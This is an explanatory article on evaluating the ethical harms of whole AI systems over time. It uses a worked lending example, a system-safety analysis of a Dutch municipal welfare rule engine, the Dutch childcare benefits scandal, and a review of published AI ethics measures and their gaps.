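# Evaluating the ethical harms of whole AI systems over time

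## Hazards, harms and what counts as the whole system

Ethical evaluation of AI examines how a system affects people, rather than how well it performs its task. Much of this work tests one part at a time, such as a dataset or a model. People can come to harm even when every part passes, because harm often arises from how the parts work together once the system is in use. That harm can also grow or fade long after testing. System safety, a branch of engineering, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how technical, human and organisational components interact and cannot be judged from any one of them alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review of 791 ethics measures, applies this view to AI and is the source of most of the vocabulary below.

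### What the system includes

An AI system consists of the data, model, outputs, users and organisation that together produce an effect. The model is the part trained on data to turn inputs into outputs, though people often call it "the AI".

Rismani and colleagues sort measures by five parts of a system, drawing on a definition from the OECD. For a lender that uses a model to score loan applications, the data or input includes both the past loans the model learned from and the form today's applicant fills in; the OECD counts material from both development and use as input. The model computes a score. The output is that score, or the resulting acceptance or refusal. User interaction covers what people do with the output: a loan officer may follow the score without looking further, or overrule it. The full system is all of these together, and some quantities, such as total energy consumption,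 exist only at that level.

The organisation is not listed separately among the five parts. Yet the lender's managers choose the cut-off score and decide whether anyone hears appeals. These choices are part of the full system and can matter more to an applicant than the model does. Rismani and colleagues themselves see value in a longer list of parts, and point out that several organisations may each supply a piece of one product built on a general-purpose model.

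How an AI system's boundary is drawn can affect who has to answer for a harm. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial recognition system using up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. The company replied that the recognition algorithm and the database behind it were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral. That reply has some force if each component is assessed separately, but a person whose face is in the database is affected by the two working together.

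A component measure quantifies something about one part of a system, such as the dataset, the model or its outputs. System-level evaluation covers effects that arise when the parts interact in actual use. Suppose the lender's model applies the same standard to everyone, and company policy lets officers reverse a refusal when an applicant phones to complain. The model passes a fairness test and the policy appears neutral. If people from one group phone far more often, the final decisions will still favour that group, and a test of the model alone will not detect this.

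### Five types of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They call these harms sociotechnical because technical choices and social conditions together produce them. The term "ethical harm" refers to the same harms. They identified five types from 172 articles and frameworks, mostly in computing research.

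Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces an unjust ranking of social groups. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that online ads with the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people than for those associated with white people. Allocative harm is the loss of opportunities, information or resources, as when job-matching software puts men's applications first. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speakers with the higher error rate have to change how they talk to get the same service.

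Interpersonal harm damages relations between people, or a person's agency, health or privacy. Shelby and colleagues quote the case of a woman who had left a controlling partner. Her car's air conditioning went off while she was driving, and after a call with customer support she discovered that a second person was using the car's app. This could have happened without any malfunction in the app. Social system harm is damage at the scale of institutions, culture, the economy or the environment. For example, bots can create a false impression of mass agreement and sway votes. This kind of harm is often indirect and need not come from any single incident.

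Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they coded, and the types also overlap in real cases. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a system that the Dutch tax authority used to predict welfare fraud, which wrongly marked thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. The authority stopped their payments and thousands of households went into debt, which is allocative harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so the accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families, which is arguably representational harm.

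"Lived experience" is a slightly awkward basis for defining harm. A patient may never find out that a diagnostic system missed their illness, and a polluted river has no experiences, although Shelby and colleagues do list environmental harm. CSET's framework is broader and counts companies, property and the natural environment as entities that can be harmed. For evaluation, the workable notion is realised harm, meaning an adverse effect that people or communities have suffered, whether or not they can name its cause.

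### From component to harm: one lender

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. It accepts 600 (60%) from group A and 420 (42%) from group B.

The component under examination is the output. An attribute is an observable property of a system or component, in this case the distribution of acceptances between the two groups. A measure is a procedure that puts a number on an attribute. Here, the evaluator divides group B's acceptance rate, 0.42, by group A's, 0.60, and gets 0.70. Interpreting that number requires a criterion, the threshold that separates an acceptable value from one that signals a hazard. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm but has not necessarily done so. A common criterion is the four-fifths rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at 0.80. With group A at 60%, the lender would have to accept at least 48% of group B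 to meet it. The lender accepts only 42%, which signals a hazard.

The harm comes later, to particular people. Some of the 580 people in group B whom the lender refused could not have repaid, but others could have, and they may now lose a house they meant to buy or borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. CSET classes a loan refusal on incorrect, discriminatory or illegal grounds as a harm event, and uses the term "harm issue" for harm that might yet occur. The ratio of 0.70 does not distinguish wrongful refusals from sound ones or show what happened to applicants afterwards. The lender cannot easily tell from its own records which of the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received the loan.

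A ratio below the threshold can arise even when the lender treats financially similar people identically. Suppose it accepts 90% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances, whichever group they belong to. If half of group A has strong finances but only a fifth of group B does, the lender accepts 60% of group A and 42% of group B. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) addresses this by computing the ratio within clusters of financially similar applicants, using US mortgage records from 2023. In the invented example, the ratio within each cluster would be 1.0. That result would change where an investigator should look, but it would not settle whether the lender is doing harm, because the difference in finances may itself come from earlier exclusion. The ratio can also miss harm, because a lender could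 accept 60% of both groups, have a ratio of 1.0, and still refuse the wrong people in group B.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts favourable or unfavourable outcomes. A lender that accepts 96% of one group and 90% of another has an acceptance ratio of about 0.94, above the four-fifths threshold, but it refuses the second group two and a half times as often. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that switching from one outcome to the other produces a different metric. They also trace how computer scientists turned a regulator's rule of thumb into a general definition of unfairness.

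The four-fifths rule of thumb comes from US hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer first checks the total selection process, and usually has to examine the individual steps only if the total shows an adverse impact. The same order suits AI systems, because the overall result shows whether there is something to explain and the component measures help to find the cause.

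The 0.80 rule is not a legal test for lenders, though the mortgage audit mistakenly attributes it to US fair lending law. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) places the rule in employment cases and explains that in lending, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, so raw approval rates are usually not enough. Even in employment, as Watkins and colleagues point out, a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful disparate impact, which is unjustified disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not it was intended.

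The law has since moved further from the rule. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, under a rule effective from July 2026. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission has also approved a final rule to rescind the hiring guidelines. An evaluator can still use 0.80 as a warning threshold, but has to defend it as a judgement about when to investigate.

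Hazards vary in how close they are to harm, and CSET names the degrees. Occurred harm has definitely happened, as when a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Probable harm involves a known weakness in a deployed system that puts identifiable people at risk. Implied harm rests on indirect evidence. In a 2020 study, for example, a diagnostic model built on commonly used X-ray data under-diagnosed some groups, but the study did not examine any system in actual use. Speculative harm depends on systems or conditions that do not exist. The lender's 0.70 likely falls under probable harm until somebody identifies a wrongful refusal, which would be an occurred harm.

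### What "dynamic" means, and why time matters

So far the lender has one number from one batch of applications. People who call for "dynamic" evaluation want more than that, but they use the word to mean three different things.

Evaluating a system over time can mean taking the same measure repeatedly. The lender computes its acceptance ratio every quarter and tracks the results. This helps even when nothing is changing, because small batches are noisy. With ten applicants in each group, six acceptances in group A and four in group B give a ratio of 0.67, and one more acceptance in group B raises it to 0.83. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence from "a longer period of time" can count where the numbers are too small to be reliable.

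A measure is time-resolved if evaluators report it as a series, or if its definition includes a rate, delay or duration. Examples of the second kind are the median number of days the lender takes to correct a wrongful refusal and the share of wrongful refusals still uncorrected after 90 days. Neither is defined at a single instant. Rismani and colleagues found similar measures in work on environmental harm, where researchers track energy use or carbon emissions throughout training and deployment.

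The most demanding sense is modelling how the system and its surroundings change each other. An evaluation that does this has a dynamic component. The lender discussed earlier accepts 90% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances. Suppose people in group B come to believe that applying is pointless unless they are well off, and half of the group's 800 weaker applicants stay away the next year. The lender now accepts 300 of the group's remaining 600 applicants, or 50%, and if group A has not changed, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.83. The ratio no longer signals a hazard, and quarterly monitoring would record an improvement, even though group B receives 120 fewer loans than before. To see what happened, the evaluator needs some account of how refusals affect who applies. The 1978 guidelines partly anticipate this problem, since they allow a smaller gap to count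 as adverse impact where an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged a group from applying.

Time matters to harm for four reasons, each calling for different evidence. First, conditions drift when data, users or surroundings change in ways that alter how a system performs, as when a recession changes which borrowers can repay. Second, feedback occurs when a system's outputs change the people or data it later handles, as with the applicants who stayed away. Third, harm can be accumulative, resulting from many events that would each be acceptable alone, such as a few extra minutes of form-filling that the same people face at every bank, landlord and employer they approach. Fourth, exposure (the number of people, uses or decisions in which a given harm could occur) can change. A lender that wrongly refuses a constant 2% of applicants harms 20 people in a year with 1,000 applications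 and 200 in a year with 10,000.

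## Tracing how a hazard becomes a harm

An evaluator may know that a lender wrongly refuses 2% of its applicants without knowing how those refusals happen or who could have prevented them. Finding out requires tracing the steps from the hazard to the person harmed. System safety has a detailed method for working out these steps in advance. CSET and the OECD have produced simpler frameworks, mainly for classifying events by whether anyone was harmed and whether an AI system was sufficiently involved.

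### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers traditionally analyse the safety of a machine by estimating how often each component will fail and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole. Leveson and Thomas point out in *STPA Handbook* (2018) that this assumes each component operates independently, behaves the same way alone as it does within the machine, and is not subject to feedback loops. These assumptions are close enough to the truth for many electromechanical machines, but much less so where software and people keep responding to each other.

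In one of their examples, from the coast of Washington State, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. Although the device and the ferries both worked as intended, nobody could drive the rental cars off when the ferries docked, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built an accident model called STAMP around cases like this. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not any component fails. Control includes procedures, insurance, regulation and the courts as well as machinery. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and uses that feedback to update its own model of the process, which guides its next action.

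Thomas (2024) illustrates how this goes wrong with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors registered a touchdown. This gave the computer a false picture of the situation, and it shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, by Leveson and Thomas's account. Shutting them down would have been right on the ground. The software met its requirements, which did not mention the false signals. A caseworker who refuses someone welfare benefits because a government record is out of date is in much the same position.

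### Working through a welfare decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such problems before they cause an accident. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios. Analysts usually go back and forth between these steps.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a Dutch municipality that uses a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine, which means it applies rules that people have written out from the legislation and does not learn from past cases. Caseworkers see its recommendation and make the final decision. The municipality describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses, and the researchers wanted to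 know how much of the surrounding system an outsider could reconstruct from that entry.

Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the municipality), and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended the workshops in which participants annotated a draft map of the system. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the safety analysis themselves.

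The first step starts from losses. A loss involves something that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, such as a life, money, privacy or a reputation. The main loss here is wrongful denial, where an eligible person goes without benefits. De Troya and colleagues add two others, deterioration in the system's performance and the inability to contest a decision.

The next step is to identify the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town. For the welfare office, one hazard would be the municipality treating an eligible applicant as ineligible. An applicant with savings may get through the weeks until an appeal succeeds, but one without savings may be unable to pay rent due on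 Friday.

De Troya and colleagues phrase their hazards differently, listing "opaque decision logic" and the failure to identify errors. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes, and opaque logic looks more like a cause. An evaluator who looks for opacity will miss people refused under a rule that is clear but wrong. The evaluator can include them by counting eligible people whom the municipality treats as ineligible, whatever the reason.

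Negating a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For example, the municipality must not treat eligible applicants as ineligible. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for cases where a hazard has already occurred. If the municipality does refuse an eligible applicant, it must find the mistake and pay before the applicant falls behind on rent. Constraints like this include a deadline, so checking them requires a time-resolved measure.

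The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can act on whom and what information comes back. For Avola, the caseworker decides on the citizen's application, and the citizen can send a complaint. The municipality commissions the software from an outside contractor, Bizzomate, which receives incident reports from Avola. The aldermen, who are above the municipal staff, hear the results of risk assessments and then approve or reject such systems before deployment. The city council, the interior ministry and parliament are above the aldermen.

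Much of this was missing from the register. Municipal staff supplied the political chain of command. The civil society participants added places to complain, such as the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the risk assessments had been done once or several times, and whether they still applied to the version of Avola now in use. This matters for harm over time because a program can change so much in two years that an assessment that was accurate when written no longer describes it.

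The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that lead to a hazard in some circumstances. De Troya and colleagues list nine ways an action can be unsafe, including wrong timing, wrong order and wrong conditions. For example, refusing an application is unsafe when the applicant is eligible, and granting it can be unsafe if the decision arrives after the eviction. They concentrate on the case where a caseworker approves an erroneous recommendation from Avola.

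One civil society participant gave a reason why a caseworker might follow Avola's recommendation. A caseworker who disagrees with it has to write a report, and quality assurance staff check whether the deviation is justified. Agreeing takes no such effort. If staff check only deviations, there is also a gap in the feedback, because nobody would review a wrongful refusal that followed the recommendation.

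The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen and how it could lead to a loss. In the researchers' first scenario, a citizen's record in a government database is out of date. Avola applies the rules correctly but recommends refusal because the record is wrong. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", misses the error, and refuses someone who is eligible.

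In the next scenario, the citizen complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. In its own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, which the researchers obtained, the municipality stated that nobody tracked error metrics. Asked which metrics it used, the municipality had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Caseworkers may therefore answer complaints one by one without anybody noticing that fifty of them have the same cause. Nobody would then ask the contractor to correct the fault, and it would affect next month's applicants too.

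Two further scenarios move from the citizen to an ombudsman and a civil society organisation. The ombudsman asks how the municipality tested its translation of law into rules and learns only that it carried out "legal tests". The civil society organisation considers going to court but has no error figures to support a claim. The original mistake occurred elsewhere, but both scenarios help to explain how it could persist for years, which a test of Avola alone would not reveal.

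All of this is hypothetical. The researchers document no wrongful denial, and they found no evidence of fundamental rights violations in the municipality's assessment. They did establish that several of the safeguards described in the register would be hard for outsiders to use, and that nobody at the municipality could quantify how often the main loss occurs.

### Deciding what counts as harm from AI

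Analysts can use STPA without deciding whether Avola is artificial intelligence, but people who collect reports of AI harm must decide this, as well as how close the connection between system and harm must be.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out CSET's framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. Under this framework, an AI harm requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, a direct link to the behaviour of a system, and that system being AI. They illustrate the difference between events and issues with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss, which they treat as a type of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone on another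 day.

Under a but-for test, a harm is directly linked to an AI system if the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. The system does not have to malfunction or be the only cause, but its presence alone is not enough. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall after staff failed to apply the brakes following a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm because the train's AI played no part in the crash.

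The OECD's definitions are looser about the link to harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and related legal obligations, property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it "could plausibly lead" to such harm. A near miss, which is an event, therefore counts as a hazard for the OECD, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the system.

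A later OECD paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, lists the ways a person reporting an incident can link it to an AI system. The direct links are that the system caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. Indirect links include overreliance, as when a physician accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool, and errors by developers, operators or users. The person reporting can choose several, which suits cases like Avola's, where the database, the software and the caseworker each play a part.

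Avola is a borderline case of AI because it runs on written rules. CSET's general framework lets its users define AI. CSET's version for its own work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, excludes rule-based algorithms. Avola would probably qualify under the OECD's definition of an AI system, which includes knowledge-based approaches, and the OECD's *What is AI?* lists rules written by people as one form of input. Suppose, then, that the outdated-record scenario came true.

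| What happens | CSET's version for the AI Incident Database | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Avola recommends refusal, the caseworker agrees, and an eligible applicant goes without benefits | No AI harm, because Avola is rule-based | AI incident, with overreliance as an indirect link |
| The same, but a machine-learning model makes the recommendation | Harm event (financial loss), if the applicant would otherwise have received the benefits | AI incident |
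| Avola recommends refusal, but the caseworker spots the outdated record in time | No AI harm | AI hazard |
| A machine-learning model recommends refusal, but the caseworker spots the outdated record in time | Harm issue, and a near-miss only if the catch was lucky or unusual | AI hazard |

The applicant who goes without benefits is equally badly off in the first two rows. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge this consequence, using the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients. Doctors had used it for decades, and it likely affected the care of tens of thousands of people. They accept that the formula is directly linked to harm but exclude it because it is not AI.

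Drawing the line there makes sense for studying how machine learning fails, because it keeps old formulas out of the data, but it can mislead an evaluator who is tracking harm over time. If a municipality replaced a learned model with written rules, it would disappear from CSET's data, and the record would show a fall in AI harm even if the municipality refused exactly the same people as before. An evaluator who follows one municipality over several years would do better to keep the decision under study constant (here, who receives benefits) and count the harms it causes, whatever technology is used to make it.

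The two frameworks also differ in how they handle harms that are hard to observe. CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Its annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred, and for the incident database they stopped trying to separate actual from potential intangible harm. Perset and Aranda don't separate tangible from intangible harm, but they do recognize that a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one, which CSET's framework so far does not. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists recurrence and reversibility among the dimensions of harm worth recording.

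### The Dutch benefits scandal, traced backwards

The analysis of Avola runs forwards from a possible fault to a possible loss. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an evaluator can start with the harm, families' debts, and work backwards. CSET's brief account attributes the false accusations of fraud to the tax authority's risk model. Official Dutch inquiries describe a more complicated process in which the model was one step.

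The debts came from demands for repayment, and their size had little to do with any algorithm. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any of the benefit, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that reading until October 2019. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000, and be able to prove that it paid €900 of its €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the family would owe the state €9,000, whereas it would owe €90 if the benefit shrank only in proportion to the costs it could prove.

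The previous step was the decision to stop a family's payments. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped, and called the treatment disproportionately harsh. These families had used the same childminding agency, which the authority suspected of fraud, and the authority acted against them as a group before it had established what each family had done. This was an administrative choice that the authority could have made with a paper list.

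The model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. (Hoffmann and Frase describe the risk factor as a second nationality, but the regulator treated the tax authority's records of dual nationality as a separate violation.) The model therefore made non-Dutch parents more likely to come under scrutiny, but it did not determine what counted as proof or how much they had to repay.

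CSET's but-for test gives different answers for different families. If officials examined a mother only because the nationality indicator raised her score, and she then lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt, her case is an AI harm, because she would probably have kept the money without the model. A family from the group of 232 would most likely have lost its benefits anyway. For both families, a proportionate repayment rule would have made the debt far smaller. To work out how much of the total harm involved the model, an evaluator would need to know how the authority selected each file, not just how many families were in debt.

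The backward trace also shows that the correction took more than two years, from the Ombudsman's report to the Council of State's change of course. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 criticised the courts and parliament itself as well as ministers and the tax authority. In STAMP's terms, these were the higher-level controllers. Parents had been sending them feedback through objections and appeals, but for years it changed very little. Removing nationality from the model would have dealt with the discrimination in selection, but not with the controllers' slow response to feedback.

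### How far to trust a proposed pathway

STPA identifies pathways but does not estimate how likely each one is. The outdated-record scenario might occur twice a week or never. A municipality with money for one improvement cannot tell from the analysis whether to spend it on fresher data or on a better complaints procedure. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. That helps when one pathway ends in a death and another in a delay, but not here, where both faults lead to the same wrongful denial.

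They reply that the missing probabilities would be of little use. To give a failure a probability, an engineer has to assume that it occurs at random with some stable pattern, and they think this isn't true of failures in software or people. Software does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had determined that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

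This argument is good for new designs, where nobody has yet observed the interactions that matter, but weaker for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions a year. The municipality could draw 400 past refusals at random and have experienced staff decide them again from corrected records. If 12 turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 5%. This would measure past errors without assuming that caseworkers make mistakes at random. The estimate can go out of date, which is a reason to repeat the check.

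Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method and advocate it, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. A longer list of scenarios is only an advantage if enough of them could actually happen, since a method that listed every conceivable scenario would also include everything the older methods found.

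Another worry is that the results depend on who takes part. In De Troya and colleagues' study, the researchers recorded what each group added to the map, and the contributions had little in common. The ombudsman's staff added the least and objected to the exercise itself. One said that their work was about "the human interest", while the map was about systems. Another noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

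The study included no caseworkers, no welfare applicants and nobody from the company that developed Avola. The researchers explain, reasonably, that their main subject was the register rather than Avola. Still, the central scenario is about caseworkers trusting software too much, and it rests on general research into automation and an outsider's guess about working conditions. A caseworker might have said that everyone in the office knows the database is unreliable and checks it by hand, or that the real problem lies in a part of the process that the study didn't map.

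The choice of losses also depends on who takes part. Leveson and Thomas say that management, regulators or customers may define them, and a person who applies for welfare is none of these in the ordinary sense. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses STPA to check the ethics of software that shortlists job applicants, and gives loss of fairness, assets and reputation as examples of losses. Nothing in the procedure would stop an employer from filling in such a list honestly and ranking its own reputation above the rejected candidate's livelihood.

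Defenders of the method can answer that it is iterative, so analysts can add a missing person or loss whenever someone points it out. They have also tried to make the results depend less on individual skill. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. This should make two teams with the same diagram more likely to produce the same scenarios, but it seems unlikely to help much with a person or an office that neither team has put on the diagram. De Troya and colleagues make a more modest case for participation, on the grounds that outsiders' questions led the safety analysts to re-examine their assumptions.

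The best way to evaluate a proposed pathway is to treat it as a chain of claims and check them one at a time. For the outdated record, the first claim is that the record was wrong on the day of the decision, which the evaluator can check against dated database entries. The second is that the wrong record changed Avola's recommendation. Since Avola follows fixed rules, the evaluator can test this by rerunning the same application with the correct record and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

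The third claim, that the caseworker relied on Avola too heavily, is harder to check and probably the one most worth testing. A refusal that matches the recommendation doesn't prove it, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake alone. The municipality could have a random half of its caseworkers write down a provisional decision before they see Avola's recommendation. If they miss outdated records just as often without the recommendation as the other half do with it, overreliance is not the explanation, and warning caseworkers about it won't help. If they miss far fewer, the scenario has passed a serious test. Checking the last claim, that the applicant was eligible and went without money, takes payment records and, ideally, a conversation with the applicant.

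Once an evaluator has checked the links, it becomes possible to attach numbers to them after all. Suppose that a municipality handles 10,000 applications from eligible people a year and that 2% involve an outdated record, which makes 200. In 30% of those, the error turns a correct grant into a recommended refusal, leaving 60. Caseworkers miss a quarter of these, so 15 eligible people go without benefits:

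10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 15

Each rate applies only to the cases that reached that step, so the calculation is valid even if the parts do not operate independently. However, the result holds only while the rates stay the same. If staff shortages the following year cause caseworkers to miss half of the wrong recommendations instead of a quarter, wrongful denials double to 30, even though Avola has not changed and would give the same answers in any test.

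## What existing ethics measures capture and what they miss

To quantify a pathway like Avola's, an evaluator needs measures of the records, the software, the caseworkers' behaviour and the applicants' losses. Computing researchers have proposed hundreds of ethics measures for AI, most of which apply to the software. In their review, Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 of these ethics measures by what they measure and which harm they relate to.

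### How the review found and sorted its measures

The reviewers started from eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and dignity, which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had drawn in 2019 from AI ethics guidelines. Their first search terms returned over 8,000 papers. They then tested 108 narrower queries and kept 22, which found 1,677 papers published between January 2017 and August 2023 in two computing databases, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore. Citations led them to another 310, some from as early as 2011, and three experts suggested 40 more.

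After removing duplicates, four researchers screened 1,618 titles and abstracts, and at least two of them read each one. A paper qualified if it was peer-reviewed and proposed a measure of how well an AI system follows one of the principles. The researchers excluded robots and other embodied systems. They read 593 papers in full and kept 257, many of which proposed several measures.

For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the component and any stated criterion, and worked out the attribute, the hazard and the type of harm. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and resolved their disagreements. The lead author coded most of the rest.

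| Principle | Measures | Share of the 791 | Component most often measured | Type of harm most often signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5%) | Representational, allocative or quality-of-service (95.6%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) | Social system (83.2%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data or input (63.4%) | Interpersonal (95.5%) |
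| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | User interaction (96.4%) | Interpersonal or social system (96.4%) |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | User interaction (62.0%) | Interpersonal (53.2%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures address two principles. Some measures also assess more than one component. Of all measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% user interaction and 16.2% the data. Few measures assess the full system. They make up 10.7% of the measures for social system harm, or about 22, and most of those concern energy.

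The measures are spread more evenly across types of harm, with 29.2% for interpersonal harm, 25.9% for social system harm, 25.0% for allocative harm, 13.1% for representational harm and 6.7% for quality-of-service harm. But some kinds of harm within these types have no measures at all. The reviewers found none for violence or abuse that technology makes easier, so nothing in the collection would have detected the former partner using the car's app. The measures for social system harm all concern either the environment or a loss of information, and about two-thirds of them are transparency measures, such as tests of how well an explanation matches a model's behaviour. None covers political harm, such as bots swaying a vote.

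### Five measures and the harm they leave out

The lender's 0.70 is a ratio that computing researchers call disparate impact. It signals the hazard that some groups systematically receive fewer benefits, but it doesn't measure how much a refusal harms anyone. A related measure, treatment equality, comes somewhat closer to measuring harm by counting mistakes. It divides false negatives (people refused who would have repaid) by false positives (people accepted who then default) and compares the result across groups. To use it, the lender would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

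Privacy measures work quite differently. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. The privacy budget, written ε, caps how much more likely a result can be under one version of that person's record than under another:

P(result, given one version of the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result, given any other version)

A second parameter, δ, is the probability that this guarantee fails. Suppose an employer surveys employees about whether they have used illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone who has used drugs will answer "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't will do so 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An employer who thought there was a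 10% chance that a particular employee had used drugs, and then saw a "yes", should raise that estimate to 25%.

The risk is that the protection is too weak, or so strong that the data become useless. The privacy budget does not account for what the employer does next. One employee might lose a promotion because of a rise from 10% to 25%, while another might be unaffected by the same rise.

The HONEST score is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. If a model completes 1,000 sentences about women and 40 of the completions are offensive, it scores 0.04. This signals that users may see harmful content, but whether they do depends on the product. One company might filter out all 40 offensive completions, while another might use a model that scores 0.01 in a children's homework app with no filter. The score also doesn't measure how a reader feels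 when she sees such a sentence about herself.

Acceptance rates measure how often people follow a system's suggestions, and a high rate can signal over-reliance. For example, two welfare offices might use software that makes 1,000 recommendations in each, 60 of them wrong. Staff in the first office accept all 940 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones. Staff in the second accept 895 correct ones and all 60 wrong ones. Both offices have an acceptance rate of 95.5%, but the second makes four times as many mistakes by following the software. An evaluator would learn more from the acceptance rate among wrong recommendations alone, which is 25% in the first office and 100% in the second, but calculating it requires checking which recommendations were wrong.

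Energy measures come closest to covering a full system. A computer that draws 500 watts while handling 50 requests a second uses 10 joules per request. Over a year of continuous use, it consumes 4,380 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying that by the carbon intensity of the local grid gives its annual emissions, which are about 1,750 kg of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour and about 220 kg on one that emits 0.05 kg. The hazard is excessive use of resources. The harm reaches people through the climate, and because the computer's emissions mix with everyone else's, nobody can trace the harm from one machine to one person.

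### What separates these measures from harm

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component measure to a harm that users experienced. To look for such a link with the HONEST score, researchers could give comparable groups of people chatbots with different scores and record how the conversations affected them. If people with the higher-scoring chatbot fared no worse, the score would be a poor predictor of harm, at least for that product.

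Only 213 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what the threshold should be. Most of these criteria required parity between groups, which is rarely fully achievable. Others were too vague to apply, such as the requirement that good explanations be "sparse" or "stable".

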